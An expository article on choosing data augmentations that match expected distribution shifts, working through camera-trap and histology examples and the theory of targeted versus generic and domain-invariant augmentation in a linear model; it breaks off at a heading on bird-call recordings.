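# Choosing data augmentations to match expected shifts between training and use

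## Data augmentation and shifts between training and use

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on transformed copies of its examples, usually with their labels unchanged. A photograph of a coyote still shows a coyote when flipped left to right, so the mirror image is a second training example that nobody has to label. Most people use augmentation to get more out of a limited dataset, but it can also be used to prepare a model for data that will differ from its training data. A builder who can foresee the difference can transform the training examples to imitate it.

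Such a difference is called a distribution shift. Camera traps, fixed cameras in the wild that are triggered by motion or body heat, are a standard example. A team of biologists trains a classifier to name the animal in each photograph, using pictures from its existing cameras, and then installs a camera somewhere else. The trees are different there, the camera points another way, and the flash may be different too. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) lists generalisation to new locations as a persistent difficulty for automatic species recognition.

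### The training objective

In supervised training every example pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ measures how badly the prediction $f(x)$ misses the label, and training adjusts the model $f$ to make the average loss over the $m$ examples small:

$$\hat L(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The builder wants the model to have a small expected loss on examples it has not seen. The average training loss is a fair estimate of this only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

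Augmentation alters one part of this formula. In place of each input $x$ the program puts a draw $x'$ from a distribution $A(x'|x)$, and it leaves the label alone:

$$\hat L_A(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim A(\cdot|x_i)}\big[\ell(f(x'),y_i)\big].$$

If the transformation is a mirror flip decided by a coin toss, $A$ gives probability one half to the original photograph and one half to its mirror image. If $A$ always returns $x$, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Computing the expectation exactly is usually impossible because a transformation such as rotation has infinitely many settings, so the program averages over a finite number of random draws.

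These copies are less informative than fresh examples. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk and Its Further Understanding* that making $M$ copies of each of $N$ examples does not produce $M\times N$ independent ones. The average loss over the copies is still an unbiased estimate of the loss on the augmented distribution, but a thousand versions of one coyote contain little information about other coyotes.

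An augmented input can keep its original label only if the transformation is label-preserving, meaning that the label is still correct afterwards. This depends on the task and on how strong the transformation is. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, give the example of handwritten digits, where a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Yang and colleagues define $A(x'|x)$ to produce only inputs with the same true label as $x$. To enforce this in their experiments, they looked at samples from the extremes of each parameter range and accepted or rejected them by eye, a procedure they describe as inefficient and risky.

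Bouyahia and colleagues split the gap between the training loss and the true loss into three parts, which come from changing the data distribution, having few original examples, and trying only some of the possible transformations. Their bound on the first part grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and augmented data, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Choosing $A$ therefore involves a trade-off between staying close to the original data, which mild transformations do, and stopping the model from memorising it, which aggressive transformations do better.

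That analysis evaluates the model on the original distribution, so any departure from that distribution counts against an augmentation. If the model will be used with a new camera, the same argument applies with the target distribution in place of the original one. The divergence that matters is then between the target distribution and the source data (the labelled examples available for training) after augmentation. A transformation that makes the training photographs more like those from the new camera reduces this divergence, even though it moves them away from the original distribution. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017) makes the related observation that the augmented loss resembles the expected loss more closely as the augmented data get closer to the true distribution.

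The training loss is no guide to choosing augmentations. *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization* (2021) finds that minimising the loss over the model and the distribution of transformations together makes the distribution collapse to a trivial one when the dataset is finite. This is unsurprising, since a model can usually fit its training images best when they are unaltered. The choice has to be based on knowledge of the shift or on data collected where the model will be used.

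### Domains

A domain is a source of data with its own characteristics, such as one camera, one hospital or one period. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, records the domain of every example along with its input and label. In some of these datasets, none of the test domains appear in training, as when test images come from a new camera. In others, the same domains appear in both training and test data but in different proportions.

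In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much more often an animal classifier errs on photographs from new cameras. Of twenty cameras in the American Southwest, they used ten for training, nine for testing and one for tuning. They also set aside the photographs that the training cameras took on odd-numbered days. The classifier named the wrong animal in 19.06% of these photographs and in 41.04% of those from the nine test cameras. Performance on new data from the training domains is called in-domain performance, and performance on data from domains absent from the labelled training data is called out-of-domain performance.

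The error doubled even though the network had trained with random crops, horizontal flips and colour distortion. These augmentations are generic, meaning that they were chosen without regard to a particular shift. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered both error rates, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but did not close the gap between them. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of cameras, so Beery and colleagues thought it unlikely to explain the gap.

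Larger geographic shifts can bring larger drops in performance. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) added a small trainable component to CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, and trained it on African camera-trap photographs. The resulting model scored 84.77% on African data and 16.17% on data from the United States. Part of this drop may be unrelated to scenery, because the two collections need not contain the same species, so the comparison is less clean than the one from the Southwest.

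### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y|x)=p(y)\,p(x|y)$, and shifts are usually named according to which factor changes. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) lists them as follows.

- Under covariate shift the inputs change, so $p(x)$ is different, but $p(y|x)$ is the same. The new camera uses infrared at night, and a biologist would still name each animal as before.
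- Under label shift the mix of labels $p(y)$ changes while $p(x|y)$ stays the same. The coyotes look as they always did, but there are twice as many of them.
- Under concept shift the relation $p(y|x)$ changes, so that the same photograph now deserves another label.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that concept shift can occur where people define classes relative to some frame of reference. Even for animals, "unusually large for this area" would be such a class.

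A short calculation shows which of these a label-preserving transformation can imitate. Drawing $x'$ from $A$ and keeping $y$ gives the augmented distribution

$$p_A(x',y)=\int A(x'|x)\,p(x,y)\,dx.$$

Summing over all $x'$ gives $p_A(y)=p(y)$, because the probabilities in $A$ add up to one. Augmentation applied evenly to every example therefore leaves the class proportions unchanged, whatever the transformation, and cannot imitate label shift. A builder who expects more coyotes could make extra copies of the coyote photographs, but the unequal counts would then be what changes the proportions, and weighting the original photographs would change them just as well.

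Data augmentation cannot prepare a model for concept shift because each augmented copy keeps its original label and so follows the old labelling rule. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes the more general point that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. That leaves covariate shift, specifically the form in which the appearance of each class changes but the class proportions and the labelling rule stay the same.

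Real shifts rarely change only one thing. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) followed 546 cameras over time and found that even at a fixed site, both the backgrounds and the mix of species change markedly from one roughly month-long interval to the next. Transforming the backgrounds would address only part of that shift.

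The boundary between the kinds of shift also depends on which part of the input is considered. Suppose most of the coyotes in the training set were photographed by one camera that faces a dead tree. The tree predicts the label in those images but not at the next camera, which looks like a change in $p(y|x)$. *GeSS* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this confusion by dividing the input into a part that determines the label and a part that adds no information about the label once the first is known. It counts a shift as concept shift only if the relation between the label and the determining part changes. By this definition, the tree's absence at the next camera is a change in inputs, and training copies that show coyotes without the tree can help. Misleading features like the tree are called spurious, and features that still predict the label in new domains are called robust.

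### Embeddings, pretraining and fine-tuning

It is easier to judge how similar two sets of photographs are from a trained network's representations of them than from their pixels. The network's encoder, $\phi$, turns an input into a vector of numbers called an embedding, and its final component, the prediction head $h$, turns that vector into a label. Inputs with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together, so one can compare datasets by measuring distances between their embeddings.

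Most builders now pretrain an encoder on a broad collection of data, often without labels, and then fine-tune it on labelled examples of the task at hand, rather than training it from scratch. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) studies a version in which pretraining pulls together the embeddings of two augmented copies of one input and pushes apart the embeddings of different inputs. Fine-tuning then minimises the average of $\ell(h(\phi(x')),y)$ over the labelled source data. Both stages therefore use augmentation, but they need not use the same $A$.

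Pretraining alone can make a model much more robust, but it does not always do so. Qu and Xie compared training from scratch with pretraining followed by fine-tuning without augmentation. Pretraining raised accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue slides from unseen hospitals from 65.2% to 91.4%. For identifying animals at unseen cameras, it raised the macro F1 score, an average over species that penalises both missed and false identifications, only from 30.4 to 31.2. Qu and Xie suggest that the generic crops used in pretraining link hospitals to one another better than they link cameras. However, the slide encoder was pretrained on unlabelled slides and the animal encoder on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, which could also explain the difference.

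More recent encoders are pretrained on far more images of living things, but their accuracy still varies by location. Jeon and colleagues tested one such encoder, BioCLIP 2, without fine-tuning. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of the 546 cameras and was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

### What the builder knows about the target

Sometimes the builder has only a description of the shift. For example, the next camera will stand in a similar landscape, but with a background nobody has photographed yet. The builder must then use domain knowledge to choose the transformation. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studies this setting, and its camera-trap method pastes animals onto other backgrounds. The builder can still test a candidate transformation by holding out some of the training cameras and treating them as new. The usefulness of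 this test depends on whether the held-out cameras differ from the rest in the way the real target will.

If the builder has a few unlabelled photographs from the new site (a small target sample), they can embed them, embed the training photographs under each candidate transformation, and prefer the transformation that brings the two sets of embeddings closest together. Without labels, though, they cannot tell whether the transformation has brought training photographs closer to new photographs of the same class.

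With a handful of labelled photographs, one can make the comparison class by class, fine-tune on the sample, or use it as a pattern for generating more training data. The sample is often too small for choosing between models by their measured accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from twenty photographs has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences one would like to detect.

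With a large unlabelled set, the builder can also pretrain the encoder on target inputs, or estimate the distribution of some measurable property among them and shape $A$ to match, as Qu and Xie do. Another option is domain adaptation, a family of methods that train on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together.

Zou and colleagues compared eleven learning methods on scientific data, from particle collisions to drug molecules, with no target data, with unlabelled target inputs, and with a few target labels. No method was best for every shift. A few labels helped most under concept shift, which fits the calculation above, since only new labels can provide information about a new labelling rule. Without target data, methods designed for unseen domains helped somewhat if the training set could be divided into groups that reflected the coming shift.

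### Before training and after deployment

A builder chooses augmentations before training. The trained model then stays fixed, so the builder can examine it before anyone relies on it, but its success depends on how well the builder forecast the data it will receive. In test-time adaptation, which Xiao and Snoek survey, the model instead trains only on source data and adapts during use as unlabelled target inputs arrive, for example by changing its parameters to make its predictions more confident. This requires no forecast, but the target data must be informative enough to learn from.

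Even labelled data from the right place may not match later conditions there. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 on everything a camera had recorded so far and tested it on the following interval. Over the twenty cameras for which they list individual results, average accuracy was 75.8% without updating and 53.2% with it. Some species had barely appeared in the training data, and the scene had changed again by the next interval. Updating only a small part of the network and correcting for the uneven numbers of each species brought the average to 82.2%.

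## Why it matters which features an augmentation changes

The generic augmentations in the experiment by Beery and colleagues did not replace the scenery behind the animal. Randomising the background as well might help, but it would also remove information about the habitat, which narrows down which animals are likely. Gao and colleagues analyse this trade-off in a simple mathematical model, where one can calculate how much a classifier gains from randomising misleading features and how much it loses from randomising useful ones.

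### Four kinds of feature

The analysis sorts features by whether they vary across domains and whether they predict the label. Both properties refer to the population $P$ of all possible domains, of which the training domains are only a sample.

| | Predicts the label | Does not predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution in every domain | Object features, $x_{\text{obj}}$: the animal itself | Noise features, $x_{\text{noise}}$: the direction the animal faces |
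| Distribution varies across domains | Robust domain features, $x_{\text{d:robust}}$: the habitat | Spurious domain features, $x_{\text{d:spu}}$: whether there are two trees or three |

These features are abstract, and the pixels of an input $x$ depend on all four kinds together.

Earlier theory usually assumed that only the object features were worth using. Gao and colleagues object that many camera-trap animals are blurred, distant or half hidden, so their species cannot be identified from their appearance alone. Habitat helps identify them, even at new cameras, because African elephants, for example, do not live in Guatemalan forests. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) adopts the same four-way split of features.

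### Three types of augmentation

Each type of augmentation replaces a different set of input features with new random values and leaves the other features and the label unchanged.

A generic augmentation redraws only the noise features, $x_{\text{noise}}$. A mirror flip is an example, since animals face left about as often at one camera as at another. A domain-invariant augmentation redraws everything that varies across domains, both $x_{\text{d:robust}}$ and $x_{\text{d:spu}}$, which is roughly like pasting each animal onto a background from any camera. A targeted augmentation redraws the spurious domain features, $x_{\text{d:spu}}$, and keeps the robust ones. For camera traps, this could mean pasting each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that have recorded its species, which changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat.

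These definitions are idealised. A real program edits pixels, and its designer has to judge which features the edit will change.

### A linear model with many domains

To compare the three types, Gao and colleagues replace the photographs with lists of numbers and the classifier with linear regression. Each domain $d$ has hidden attributes $\mu^{(d)}=[\mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}},\mu^{(d)}_{\text{spu}}]$, of which $p_{\text{robust}}$ are robust and $p_{\text{spu}}$ are spurious, for a total of $p_{\text{dom}}=p_{\text{robust}}+p_{\text{spu}}$. Every attribute varies across domains independently of the others, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$.

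An example from domain $d$ shows these attributes only imperfectly. Its domain features equal $\mu^{(d)}$ plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, much as a single photograph shows only part of a forest. The variance ratio $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$ measures how much domains differ from one another compared with examples from the same domain. The object and noise features follow a standard normal distribution everywhere. The label is a number,

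$$y=\beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}}+\beta_{\text{robust}}^\top\mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}}+\varepsilon,$$

where $\beta_{\text{obj}}$ and $\beta_{\text{robust}}$ are the true weights and $\varepsilon$ is random error with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The spurious attributes do not appear in it.

Training fits a vector of weights $\hat\theta$ by least squares to unlimited examples from each of $D$ domains. The risk $R(\hat\theta)$ is the mean squared error over the whole population of domains. The theorems concern the excess risk $R(\hat\theta)-R(\theta^*)$, where $\theta^*$ is the best linear model for that population. Even $\theta^*$ has a risk of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\tau^2\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, because its only information about the robust attributes comes from noisy features.

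With unlimited examples, least squares finds the correct weights for the object and noise features under all three types of augmentation. Any difference in risk therefore comes from the domain features.

### The finite-domain effect

A made-up example with two cameras shows how a spurious feature can look useful. One camera is in forest, facing a dead tree, and the other is in savanna, facing open ground. The example has one robust attribute, $+1$ for forest and $-1$ for savanna, and one spurious attribute, $+1$ for a dead tree and $-1$ for none. The label equals the robust attribute, and the feature noise has variance $\sigma^2=0.1$.

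In these two domains, the tree is a second noisy measurement of the habitat, and averaging two noisy measurements is more accurate than relying on one, so least squares gives each feature a weight of 0.48. On more photographs from the same two cameras, this model has a mean squared error of 0.048, compared with 0.091 for a regression that uses only the habitat feature. Across new cameras, where trees and habitats occur independently, the error rises to 0.55 for the model that uses both features and stays at 0.09 for the habitat-only model. At a forest camera without a dead tree, the two features' contributions cancel, so the average prediction is 0, although the correct answer is 1.

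More photographs from the two cameras would not help, since the calculation already assumes infinitely many. Gao and colleagues call this the finite-domain effect. In general, least squares without augmentation gives the domain features the weights

$$\hat\theta=(\sigma^2I+M)^{-1}M\beta,\qquad M=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mu^{(d)}\mu^{(d)\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta=[\beta_{\text{robust}},0]$. The matrix $M$ records how the attributes vary together across the training domains. In the whole population it would be $\tau^2I$, with no association between robust and spurious attributes. A small sample of domains contains chance associations, and only more domains can remove them.

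### The four theorems

One quantity appears in all the bounds:

$$C=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

It is the excess risk of a model that ignores the domain features. The expectations below are averages over random draws of the $D$ training domains.

Theorem 1 concerns training without augmentation. If $D<p_{\text{dom}}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat\theta^{\text{unaug}})-R(\theta^*)\big]\ \ge\ C\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right).$$

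The bound holds because the attributes of $D$ domains span at most $D$ of the $p_{\text{dom}}$ possible directions. The training domains do not vary along any other direction, so least squares gives it zero weight. All directions are equivalent in this model, so on average a share $1-D/p_{\text{dom}}$ of the squared length of $\beta$ lies in directions where the training domains provide no information. A corollary extends the bound to generic augmentation, because redrawing the noise features leaves the domain features unchanged and, with unlimited examples, produces exactly the same model as training without augmentation.

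Theorem 2 gives an upper bound for targeted augmentation. It assumes $\gamma^2>1$ and holds for any $r$ between 0 and 1, provided that $D>2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat\theta^{\text{tgt}})-R(\theta^*)\big]\ \le\ C\left(\frac1D+\frac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D(1+\gamma^2r)^2}\right).$$

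Once the program has redrawn the spurious features, they are unrelated to the label even in the training data, so least squares gives them zero weight and only $p_{\text{robust}}$ directions are left to learn. The condition on $D$ ensures that, with probability at least $1-1/D$, the training domains vary at least $r$ times as much as the population in every robust direction. A larger $r$ gives a tighter bound but requires more domains. The bound shrinks as $(\log D)/D$, close to the $1/N$ rate at which the in-domain excess risk of ordinary regression shrinks with $N$ examples.

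Theorem 3 combines these results. Suppose that $\gamma^2>1$ and that there are few robust attributes relative to the total:

$$p_{\text{robust}}<\frac{p_{\text{dom}}}{\log(2p_{\text{dom}})}\cdot\frac{1}{4\left(1+\gamma^4/(\gamma^2-1)^2\right)}.$$

Then targeted augmentation has a strictly lower expected risk than no augmentation whenever

$$\frac{4\gamma^4}{(\gamma^2-1)^2}(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(2p_{\text{dom}})<D<p_{\text{dom}}-4(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(2p_{\text{dom}}).$$

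In this range, there are enough domains to learn the robust features but too few to learn all the domain features. The upper bound of Theorem 2 is also below the lower bound of Theorem 1. The proof simplifies both bounds, so the true range is wider.

Theorem 4 is an exact result for domain-invariant augmentation. For every $D$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat\theta^{\text{inv}})-R(\theta^*)\big]=C.$$

After this augmentation, none of the domain features is related to the label, so their weights are all zero. Additional domains cannot help because the augmentation erases the information they would have provided. A lemma in the proofs implies that, when $\gamma^2>1$, the excess risk without augmentation never exceeds $C$. So in that case, with unlimited examples, randomising everything that varies across domains is never better than not augmenting.

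### A worked case

This example has a variance ratio of $\gamma^2=10$, $D=200$ training domains, and 5 robust and 500 spurious attributes, so $p_{\text{dom}}=505$. We measure risk in units of the label variance that the robust attributes explain, so $\tau^2\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2=1$. These values give $C=10/11\approx0.909$.

Without augmentation, or with generic augmentation, the excess risk is at least

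$$0.909\times\left(1-\frac{200}{505}\right)=0.909\times0.604\approx0.55.$$

With domain-invariant augmentation it is exactly $C$, or 0.91.

For targeted augmentation, choose $r=0.2$. The logarithm is $\log(4\times200\times5)=\log4000\approx8.29$. Theorem 2 then requires more than $2\times7\times8.29/0.8^2\approx181$ domains, which 200 satisfies. The excess risk is at most about

$$0.909\times\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{2\times7\times8.29}{200\times(1+10\times0.2)^2}\right)=0.909\times(0.0050+0.0645)\approx0.06.$$

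The best linear model has a risk of $1/11\approx0.09$ plus the label noise. Training without augmentation adds at least six times $1/11$ to this risk, while targeted augmentation adds less than $1/11$. Training without augmentation would need about 470 domains for its lower bound in Theorem 1 to fall to the level that targeted augmentation guarantees with 200.

With these numbers, Theorem 3 applies only when there are 240 to 311 domains, but the advantage at 200 follows directly from comparing the bounds in Theorems 1 and 2. No one can count the spurious attributes of a real photograph, so the theorems can guide the design of augmentations but do not predict the size of the gain on a real dataset.

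### Simulations with limited data

Gao and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with the same variance ratio and numbers of attributes, adding 500 noise features. They fitted the weights by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, and measured the error on 1,000 new domains.

With 100,000 training examples, the results matched the theorems. Without augmentation, the error started high and fell slowly as the number of domains grew, and generic augmentation did not lower it. Targeted augmentation reduced the error substantially, even when the number of domains was outside the range that Theorem 3 covers. Domain-invariant augmentation left the error high and constant.

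With 5,000 examples, generic augmentation did lower the error on both training domains and new ones. A regression with so little data can use the 500 noise features to memorise individual examples, and redrawing those features prevents this. The error on new domains was still much higher than with targeted augmentation when there were fewer than 1,000 domains. Domain-invariant augmentation beat both generic augmentation and no augmentation when there were few domains, but fell behind as the number of domains grew.

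A builder who checks only in-domain performance could miss the benefit of targeted augmentation. When there were few domains, targeted augmentation gave a slightly higher in-domain error than generic or no augmentation, just as the habitat-only model did worse on the original cameras in the two-camera example.

### If new domains come from a different population

The theorems assume that the training and test domains come from the same population. The only shift they consider is the one that arises from having sampled few domains. A formula in the proofs gives the risk of any weights $\theta$ on the domain features, which makes it possible to try other populations:

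$$R(\theta)=\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sigma^2\|\theta\|^2+(\beta-\theta)^\top T(\beta-\theta).$$

Here $T$ is the average of $\mu^{(d)}\mu^{(d)\top}$ over the test domains, which is $\tau^2I$ in the original population.

Suppose the new cameras face scenery unlike any in training, so that the spurious attributes take extreme values. A model trained with targeted augmentation gives these attributes zero weight, so its risk does not change. If the robust attributes vary more instead, the risk rises moderately. With the numbers from the worked case, $\theta$ approaches $\tfrac{10}{11}\beta$ as the number of training domains grows. In that limit, a tenfold increase in the variance of the robust attributes raises the risk from 0.09 to 0.17, excluding label noise.

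The model does much worse if habitat no longer predicts species at all in the new region. It still uses habitat, and its excess risk is exactly $C$, or 0.91, while a model trained with domain-invariant augmentation has none. Keeping a habitat feature that has become useless therefore adds as much risk as discarding one that is still useful. Given only these two augmentations, the builder should preserve the feature if its relation to the label is more likely than not to hold. Gao and colleagues think that it nearly always will for wild animals in their natural habitats. Their method does not protect against a change in that relation, or against other shifts that nobody prepared for.

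*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model in which a hidden factor affects both the input and the label. In the test, the input is set independently of that factor, which breaks the association the factor created. The paper considers augmentations that leave the true effect of the input on the label unchanged, and treats them as simulated interventions. With unlimited data, such an augmentation never makes the estimate of that effect worse. It improves the estimate only if it perturbs the input along spurious features, so it is still necessary to know which features those are.

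This is consistent with Theorem 4, according to which randomising too much can do harm, because the tests differ. Moving an animal to another habitat does not change its species, and Akbar and colleagues test with the association between habitat and species removed, so randomising habitat is harmless by their standard. Gao and colleagues test on new domains where that association still holds, so randomising habitat can do harm.

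### If average performance is not enough

All four theorems average over new domains, so they allow a model to do well at most cameras and very badly at a few. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, instead ask how many domains a learner needs to keep the error below a threshold $t$ on almost every new domain. They do not assume a linear model, but they do assume that some available model has an error comfortably below $t$ on every domain and that the test domains come from the same population as the training domains.

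Their answer depends on a number $k$, the domain shattering dimension, which measures how freely the available models can trade success on some domains for failure on others. It is the size of the largest set of domains such that, however one divides the set in two, some model has an error below $t-\alpha$ on every domain in one part and above $t$ on every domain in the other, where $\alpha$ is a fixed margin. The proposed learner picks the model whose worst error on the $n$ training domains is smallest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains on which that model's error exceeds $t$ is at most of order

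$$\frac{k\log^2n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no learner can do much better in general.

Ordinary training on pooled data can fail this stricter test. Dwork and colleagues compare a classifier that errs 30% of the time on every domain with one that never errs on half the domains but errs 50% of the time on the rest. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

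Removing models from consideration cannot raise $k$. Targeted augmentation discourages models that rely on spurious features, which suggests a more general reason why it reduces the number of domains needed. This connection is informal, because Dwork and colleagues do not analyse augmentation.

### If the designer sorts or redraws the features badly

Targeted augmentation also depends on the designer knowing which domain features are spurious. In the linear model, suppose the designer of the worked case overlooks 245 of the 500 spurious features, so that 250 domain features remain unchanged. Theorem 1 then applies with 250 in place of 505, and the excess risk is at least $0.909\times(1-200/250)\approx0.18$. Redrawing one of the five robust features also adds $0.909/5\approx0.18$ to the risk if all five matter equally. The excess risk from overlooking spurious features falls as the number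 of training domains grows, but adding domains can't make up for a robust feature that the augmentation has erased.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) considers the condition of "sufficient and diverse training domains" impractical and any guarantee that rests on it weak. That is a reason to sort features by hand rather than rely on varied training domains to reveal which ones are spurious.

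A designer who identifies the right features may still be unable to redraw them completely. Colour jitter, for instance, perturbs a photograph's colours without replacing them. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, show how such partial changes affect regression. Besides the prediction error, the augmented squared loss contains a penalty $\theta^\top\Lambda\theta$, where $\Lambda$ is the average covariance that the augmentation introduces into the features. The more an augmentation varies a feature, the more strongly training discourages a large weight on it.

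In the two-camera example, adding noise of variance 0.9 to the tree feature, instead of redrawing it, lowers the feature's weight from 0.48 to 0.08 and the error on new cameras from 0.55 to 0.10. A complete redraw lowers the error to 0.09, so an imperfect augmentation can give most of the benefit if it perturbs the right feature strongly enough. The theory of Morisset and colleagues also covers limited data and augmentations that change the labels, but its test data come from the training distribution, so it does not predict performance in new domains.

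### If labels do not survive

Finally, the theorems assume that the augmentation leaves the object features intact, so every label stays correct. A program that cuts out animals will sometimes miss one and paste an empty patch into an image labeled "coyote". Suppose this happens at random in a fraction $q$ of the copies in the linear model and replaces the object features with unrelated values. Least squares then learns the weights $(1-q)\beta_{\text{obj}}$, and the excess risk grows by $q^2\|\beta_{\text{obj}}\|^2$. A failure rate of 10% adds excess risk equal to 1% of the label variance that the object features explain, and a rate of 50% adds 25%. Occasional failures do little harm as long as they affect all classes equally, but if the program mostly missed small animals, the classifier would learn to associate empty scenes with small species.

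Labels may also be wrong before any augmentation. Zheng and Teng (2026) analyse this case for both familiar and unseen domains in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*. Their bound on the training loss includes a term that is proportional to the share of wrong labels and that further training does not reduce. Their error bounds also become looser when they add augmentation, and they conclude from this that augmentation makes learning less stable. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, since a looser upper bound does not show that the actual error is higher. The paper is under peer review, and Zheng and Teng warn that the proofs may contain minor errors.

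## Randomising what differs between cameras, hospitals and microphones

Gao and colleagues designed targeted augmentations for three real datasets: iWildCam (camera-trap photographs), Camelyon17 (tissue slides from several hospitals) and BirdCalls (sound recordings). For each dataset, they worked out what differs between sites and which of those differences help to predict the label, then looked for a transformation that randomises only the rest.

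### Animals on other cameras' backgrounds

The iWildCam training set contains 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras, and a classifier has to choose among 182 classes, one of which is "empty". Photographs from the same camera have almost the same background, and the ideal augmentation replaces that background with one from a similar habitat.

Gao and colleagues call their method Copy-Paste (Same Y), where Y is the label. It cuts out the animal along its outline and pastes it onto a random empty photograph from a training camera that has recorded the same species. The training set has 48,021 empty photographs, so backgrounds are plentiful. When the training example is itself labelled "empty", the method leaves it unchanged.

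For each photograph, the program needs the camera's identity and the animal's position in the frame. iWildCam already included outlines of the animals, made automatically by one network that draws a box around each animal and another that traces the shape inside the box. The program uses the list of species at each camera in place of a habitat map.

Gao and colleagues checked this substitute by pasting animals only onto backgrounds from the same country, using approximate coordinates that exist for about half the locations. The out-of-domain score was 36.7, compared with 36.5 for the species rule, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The check is loose because all cameras of unknown location counted as a single country.

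The species rule does little for animals that few cameras have recorded. If a species appears at only one training camera, every paste puts the animal back into that camera's scenery, so the trees there predict the species as well as before.

### Colour changes in stain space

Before examining tissue, pathologists stain it with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns the surrounding material pink. The exact shades vary between laboratories. In Camelyon17, a classifier learns to detect whether a small patch of a slide contains a tumour, using training patches from three hospitals. In these hospitals, tumour patches differ in average colour from healthy ones, so the classifier can partly separate them with a colour threshold that may fail at other hospitals.

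The hospitals' patients also differ. At two of the training hospitals, most patients had an earlier stage of breast cancer, while nearly half at the third had a later stage. The stage affects the size and number of tumours in the lymph nodes and is related to how the tissue looks under the microscope. These features vary between hospitals but are useful at all of them, so the augmentation should change the tissue's colour and preserve its shapes.

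Gao and colleagues took a suitable method from the medical literature. In *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology Using PHH3 as a Reference*, Tellez, Balkenhol and colleagues (2018) wanted a network that could find dividing cells in slides from any laboratory, so they simulated the variation between laboratories. Collecting training slides from many laboratories is expensive and still misses some of that variation. Standardising the colours requires processing every slide, including those the model is later used on.

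Their method relies on the physics of dyes. Each dye absorbs a fraction of the light that passes through it, so the effects of several dyes add up on a logarithmic scale. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, the program converts the colour $x$ of a pixel into amounts of dye,

$$S=-\log(x+\epsilon)\,M^{-1},$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix that describes the colour of each dye and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. It then draws a factor $\alpha$ between $1-\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$ and an offset $\beta$ between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, and converts the altered amounts back into a colour:

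$$x'=\exp\big[-(\alpha S+\beta)M\big]-\epsilon.$$

Suppose, to simplify, that there is only one dye and it lets through 61% of the light at some point, which corresponds to an amount of 0.5. With $\sigma=0.1$, the most extreme draw raises the amount to $1.1\times0.5+0.1=0.65$, so the point lets through 52%. The cell keeps its outline but looks as if a laboratory had stained it more heavily.

Tellez and colleagues trained on slides from 18 patients, all stained and scanned at one medical centre in the Netherlands. They standardised the colours of these slides first, so that the network could not learn about stain variation from the originals. In a public competition with slides from many centres, the system was among the three best on most tasks. The system also distilled several networks into one, so this result does not isolate the augmentation's effect.

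A year later, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) ran a broader comparison in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*. It covered four tasks and nine laboratories, with all the training slides coming from one laboratory. They wrote that the slides altered by colour augmentation should cover the full range of colours in the training data and in future test data. Colour normalisation instead moves all slides towards a single template.

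The designer has to guess how far the target colours will differ from the training colours in order to cover them. Tellez and colleagues set the ranges by looking at the altered images, and tested a light version with changes of up to 0.05 and a strong one with changes of up to 0.2. Gao and colleagues chose between 0.05 and 0.1. Even the normalisation method that Tellez and colleagues propose depends on such a guess, because it is a network trained to restore slides after heavy colour augmentation.

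### Bird calls on other recordings

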